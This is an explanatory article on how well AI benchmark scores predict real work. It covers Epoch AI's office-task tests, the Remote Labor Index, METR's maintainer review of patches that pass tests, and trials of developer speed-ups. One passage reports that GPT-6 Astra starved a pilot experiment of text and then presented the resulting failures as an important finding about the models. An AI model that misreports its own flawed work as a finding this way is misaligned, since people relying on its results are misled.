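Most paid work outside mathematics and programming has no answer key. A client or manager decides whether it is good enough, often after giving vague instructions and leaving the worker to find the relevant information. Several groups have tested models on work like this, and others have measured how much faster people work with AI. Comparing their results with benchmark scores is the most direct way to check how well the scores predict performance on real work.

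### Office tasks at Epoch AI

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents three tasks that people at the organisation had done, most of them close to his own job. The agents failed all three. Ho argued that more researchers should subjectively judge agents' performance on realistic work, because the usual benchmarks all seem to have the same bottlenecks.

Epoch AI expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 edition, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

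In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report how Epoch AI scored models' work against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

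A model can meet most rubric items and still complete almost no tasks, because one missed item can make the whole task unacceptable, just as a small error can ruin a long job. If a model met each of 20 rubric items 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. To complete half of such tasks, it would need to meet each item about 97% of the time. Real rubric items are not independent, but a rubric score could still rise a long way before many tasks became acceptable.

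Some rubric items also matter far more than others. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A mistake like that may cause the model to fail only a few items, but it makes the experiment's conclusion wrong. Hong and colleagues also saw models propose promising research directions and then struggle to turn them into workable experiments.

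The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's house style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer drew a clean, simple one. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

The 65% slightly understates what the models can do for Epoch AI, because the researchers removed a basic chart-drawing task that Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. With that task included as a twelfth and given full marks, the average would be about 68%, and the models would have passed one task in twelve instead of none. Removing tasks as models master them will make later editions understate progress, as any hard subset does.

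Eleven tasks are too few for fine comparisons. If a model's score typically varies by 25 points from one task to another, its average has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The tasks and standards also come from a single research organisation, Epoch AI, and another employer might accept work that it would reject.

In November, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch AI's work. None met the standard for employees, although the first two have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This result alone doesn't show whether they came closer than the October leaders, since models at 65% and 90% would both fail.

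### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index has a larger sample and gives no partial credit. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for real clients. An AI agent attempts each project, and human graders compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six of the 240 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, or nearly 100 projects. The same table gives about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were only about two months older. The standard error of this 20-point difference is about 4 points, so sampling error can't explain it.

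Progress on freelance work was rapid, but slower than on some reasoning tests. The odds of success (the ratio of accepted projects to rejected ones) grew about 27-fold in 13 months, compared with about 270-fold on ARC-AGI-2, the set of grid puzzles, in the 13 months to June 2026. A forecaster would have expected too much progress by assuming that freelance work would follow the puzzles, and far too little by relying on the 2.5%.

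Anthropic has a commercial interest in its own model's score, and agents in 2026 had better tools as well as better models. The score also leaves out the time it takes to check the work. A client who receives acceptable work 41% of the time, without being told which projects failed, has to inspect every one. Checking a short animation takes minutes, but checking a set of engineering drawings may take a professional several hours.

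Fable 5.2 can satisfy graders on two fifths of the freelance projects but can't meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. This may be partly because freelance projects are better specified than most work inside an organisation. A freelancer's client has to supply the necessary files and write instructions that an outsider can follow.

### Patches that pass the tests

Both tests differ from ordinary benchmarks in many ways, so it is hard to tell why the scores are lower. METR (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in March, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which grades code with automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the software) also reads each change and decides whether to merge it into the official version.

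METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, that five models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also included 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged. It didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

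The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which suggests that their decisions depend partly on taste. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%.

| Measure, averaged over five models | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passes the automatic tests | about 56% |
| Maintainer would merge the patch | about 21% |
| Maintainer would merge it, adjusted for the human baseline | about 32% |

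The adjusted gap is 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing patches fail review. The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the human baseline, which is based on 47 patches and could easily be 7 points too high or too low. An error of that size would move the gap by about 3 points, so it would still be large.

Some maintainers' objections concerned style or the project's coding standards. Others were more serious, such as a patch that broke other code or didn't fix the reported fault. The mix of objections changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 didn't get many more patches merged than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. The benchmark scores therefore reflected a real improvement that the merge rate didn't show.

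METR also asked whether merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores. Across the five models, merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. Counting only models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. These figures are too uncertain to support a conclusion about the pace of progress.

The study gave the models a harder job than a human contributor usually has, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR expects better instructions would fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and the newest model in the study is now more than a year old. FrontierCode has since built a maintainer's standard into the benchmark.

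### Research tasks that need judgement

METR added tasks without automatic scoring to the capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the findings from a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

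Models show signs of progress on the first task. A year earlier, METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", and it rates those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". If the bar is lower than what METR's staff would need for their own work, this is consistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful. A scale with a few verbal grades can show improvement but gives little idea of how fast it is. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

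METR saw a similar split when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model did very well on hard software tasks, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, METR found that the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A program that counts correct answers can't test whether a model chooses good measures, because the program's author has already chosen one.

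By September, METR was testing Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's results in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

OpenAI has found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. But the suite's tasks are both easier to do and easier to check, so the comparison can't separate the effects of difficulty and automatic scoring. MIT Technology Review reported that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

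Evaluators can also measure useful research by how fast a whole company progresses. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

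METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate of acceleration. Even if the estimate is accurate, it can't validate benchmarks, because it uses benchmark results to measure the company's progress. If benchmarks overstate how much the models have improved at useful work, the estimate will overstate the acceleration too.

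### Experiments on people using AI

A model that can't finish a job alone may still save a person time. It may also waste time if the person has to find and correct its mistakes. Randomised experiments can measure the net effect.

METR ran a trial from February to June 2025, when AI tools were much weaker than they are now. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Many people had expected a speed-up, because the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own.

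In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, 143 software projects and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The table compares the two trials with a later pilot, which used a different design.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change in time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AI allowed or not | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
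| Second trial, 10 returning developers | AI allowed or not | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | AI allowed or not | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |
| November 2026 pilot | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 | 45% shorter | |

Both results from the second trial are compatible with no effect, but METR believes they understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

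An experiment can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand, and AI cuts four of them to two hours and saves 10% of the time on the other six. AI then saves 42% of the time across all ten, but if the developer submits only those six, the experiment will measure 10%.

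The recorded times were unreliable too. Many developers ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so it is hard to say how long any one task took. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the effect reliably.

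The pilot avoids most of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone used AI and worked on the same task, so participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't choose a favourable task. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model (giving it extra training) run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

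This result is the difference between two models, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier trials of working with and without AI. The outcome was also a program's running time, and the strongest evidence of progress in AI comes from tasks like this, whose results a computer can measure exactly.

A ratio of times can also make a small difference in results look large. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group had cut the script's running time by 50% after 4.4 hours and by 52% after eight. The Fable 5 group would then produce the same 1.8-fold figure by being only 2 points ahead at 4.4 hours. The ratio is useful to an employer who pays by the hour for a fixed result, but one who wants the fastest possible script should compare the scripts after eight hours.

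### Explanations of the gap

The best-supported explanation is that benchmark makers choose tasks that are easy to grade, which are also easier for developers to train models on. METR's merge check is the clearest evidence because it kept the tasks and patches the same and changed only the grader. The results on Epoch AI's open-ended work and METR's research tasks also fit this explanation, although those tasks may be harder in other ways.

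If this explanation is right, progress should also look slower where developers have trained their models less intensively. Epoch AI found a speed-up in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML, where models work without external tools. Developers have not focused on that setup in recent training. This fits the explanation, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change in speed.

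Missing context probably also matters. Benchmark instructions usually contain everything a model needs, while an employee relies on years of conversations about what colleagues have tried and what customers dislike. Missing context may explain why patches ignored a project's coding standards. But Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style and still drew a cluttered chart, so having the information isn't always enough. Measuring the effect of context would require giving the same model the same tasks with different amounts of background, which none of these studies did.

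Strict pass standards explain how a model can score 65% on Epoch AI's rubric without producing any acceptable results, but they explain much less of the gap in METR's merge check. METR rescored that study, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this looser standard, but the models' scores under it were still only about half of their test scores.

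Companies need time to change their procedures and train their staff, so economic statistics can lag behind what models can do. Slow adoption can't explain the failures in the studies described here, because researchers gave the work directly to the models.

Hong and colleagues suggest that flaws in AI work explain some of the delay that people attribute to slow adoption. If work meets 65% of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix the faults, and may save little time. If they are right, use should rise quickly once a model passes the threshold for a task, as it did with Epoch AI's basic charts. But Epoch AI is a small organisation that studies AI, and a hospital or bank would probably take much longer to change how it works after a model passed the same threshold.

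The gap may also be closing quickly. Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index was about 16 times the best score of a year earlier, and METR's grades for test design improved over a similar period. The pessimistic results also come from only 11 office tasks, four maintainers and a few subjective research tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more creative tests, told MIT Technology Review that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

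The point about rapid progress is strong because the Remote Labor Index is large enough to rule out chance as the main cause. The objection to subjective grading is weaker. Unreliable graders do reject some good work, as the maintainers did with nearly a third of the human patches, but researchers can correct for this by having the same people grade human work without knowing who did it. METR did this and still found a large gap.

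### Which scores predict real work

No one has yet shown that a benchmark score reliably predicts these outcomes. To show this, someone would have to forecast the outcomes from the scores, test the forecasts on new models, and compare them with a simple alternative, such as assuming that progress continues at its recent rate.

The most direct evidence is for SWE-bench Verified, and that evidence is mixed. Test scores and merge rates both rose over the period METR studied, but the scores were far higher than the share of patches that maintainers would accept. Scores of 40–52% in early 2025 also did not indicate that experienced developers would work more slowly with AI.

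Five models are too few to show how closely test scores and merge rates are related. If the correlation across five models were 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99. With 30 models, the range would narrow to about 0.6 to 0.9.

The Epoch Capabilities Index looks more promising, at least for freelance work. The table compares index values with published scores on the Remote Labor Index.

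| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

The two models with the same index value have about the same success rate on freelance projects. From GPT-5 to those two models, the log-odds of success rose by 2.7, or about 0.14 per index point. If the next five points had brought the same gain per point, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 35%. GPT-5's true rate is uncertain because it completed only about four projects, so the forecast could reasonably have been from 30% to 41%. Fable 5.2's actual score was at the top of that range.

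A calculation made after all the scores are known is weaker evidence than a forecast, and four models are too few to establish a general rule. GPT-5 was also tested a year earlier, probably with different tools. A useful next check would be to take several new models, including cheap and open-weight ones as well as the leaders, and predict their freelance scores from their index values before anyone tests them.

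The index can't yet predict success at Epoch AI's own work. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were 3 points apart on the index and tied on the rubric, but 11 tasks are too few to test such a small gap. By November, the leading models had gained 5 points but still didn't meet the employee standard. Until some models pass and others fail, nobody can tell which index value, if any, corresponds to acceptable work.
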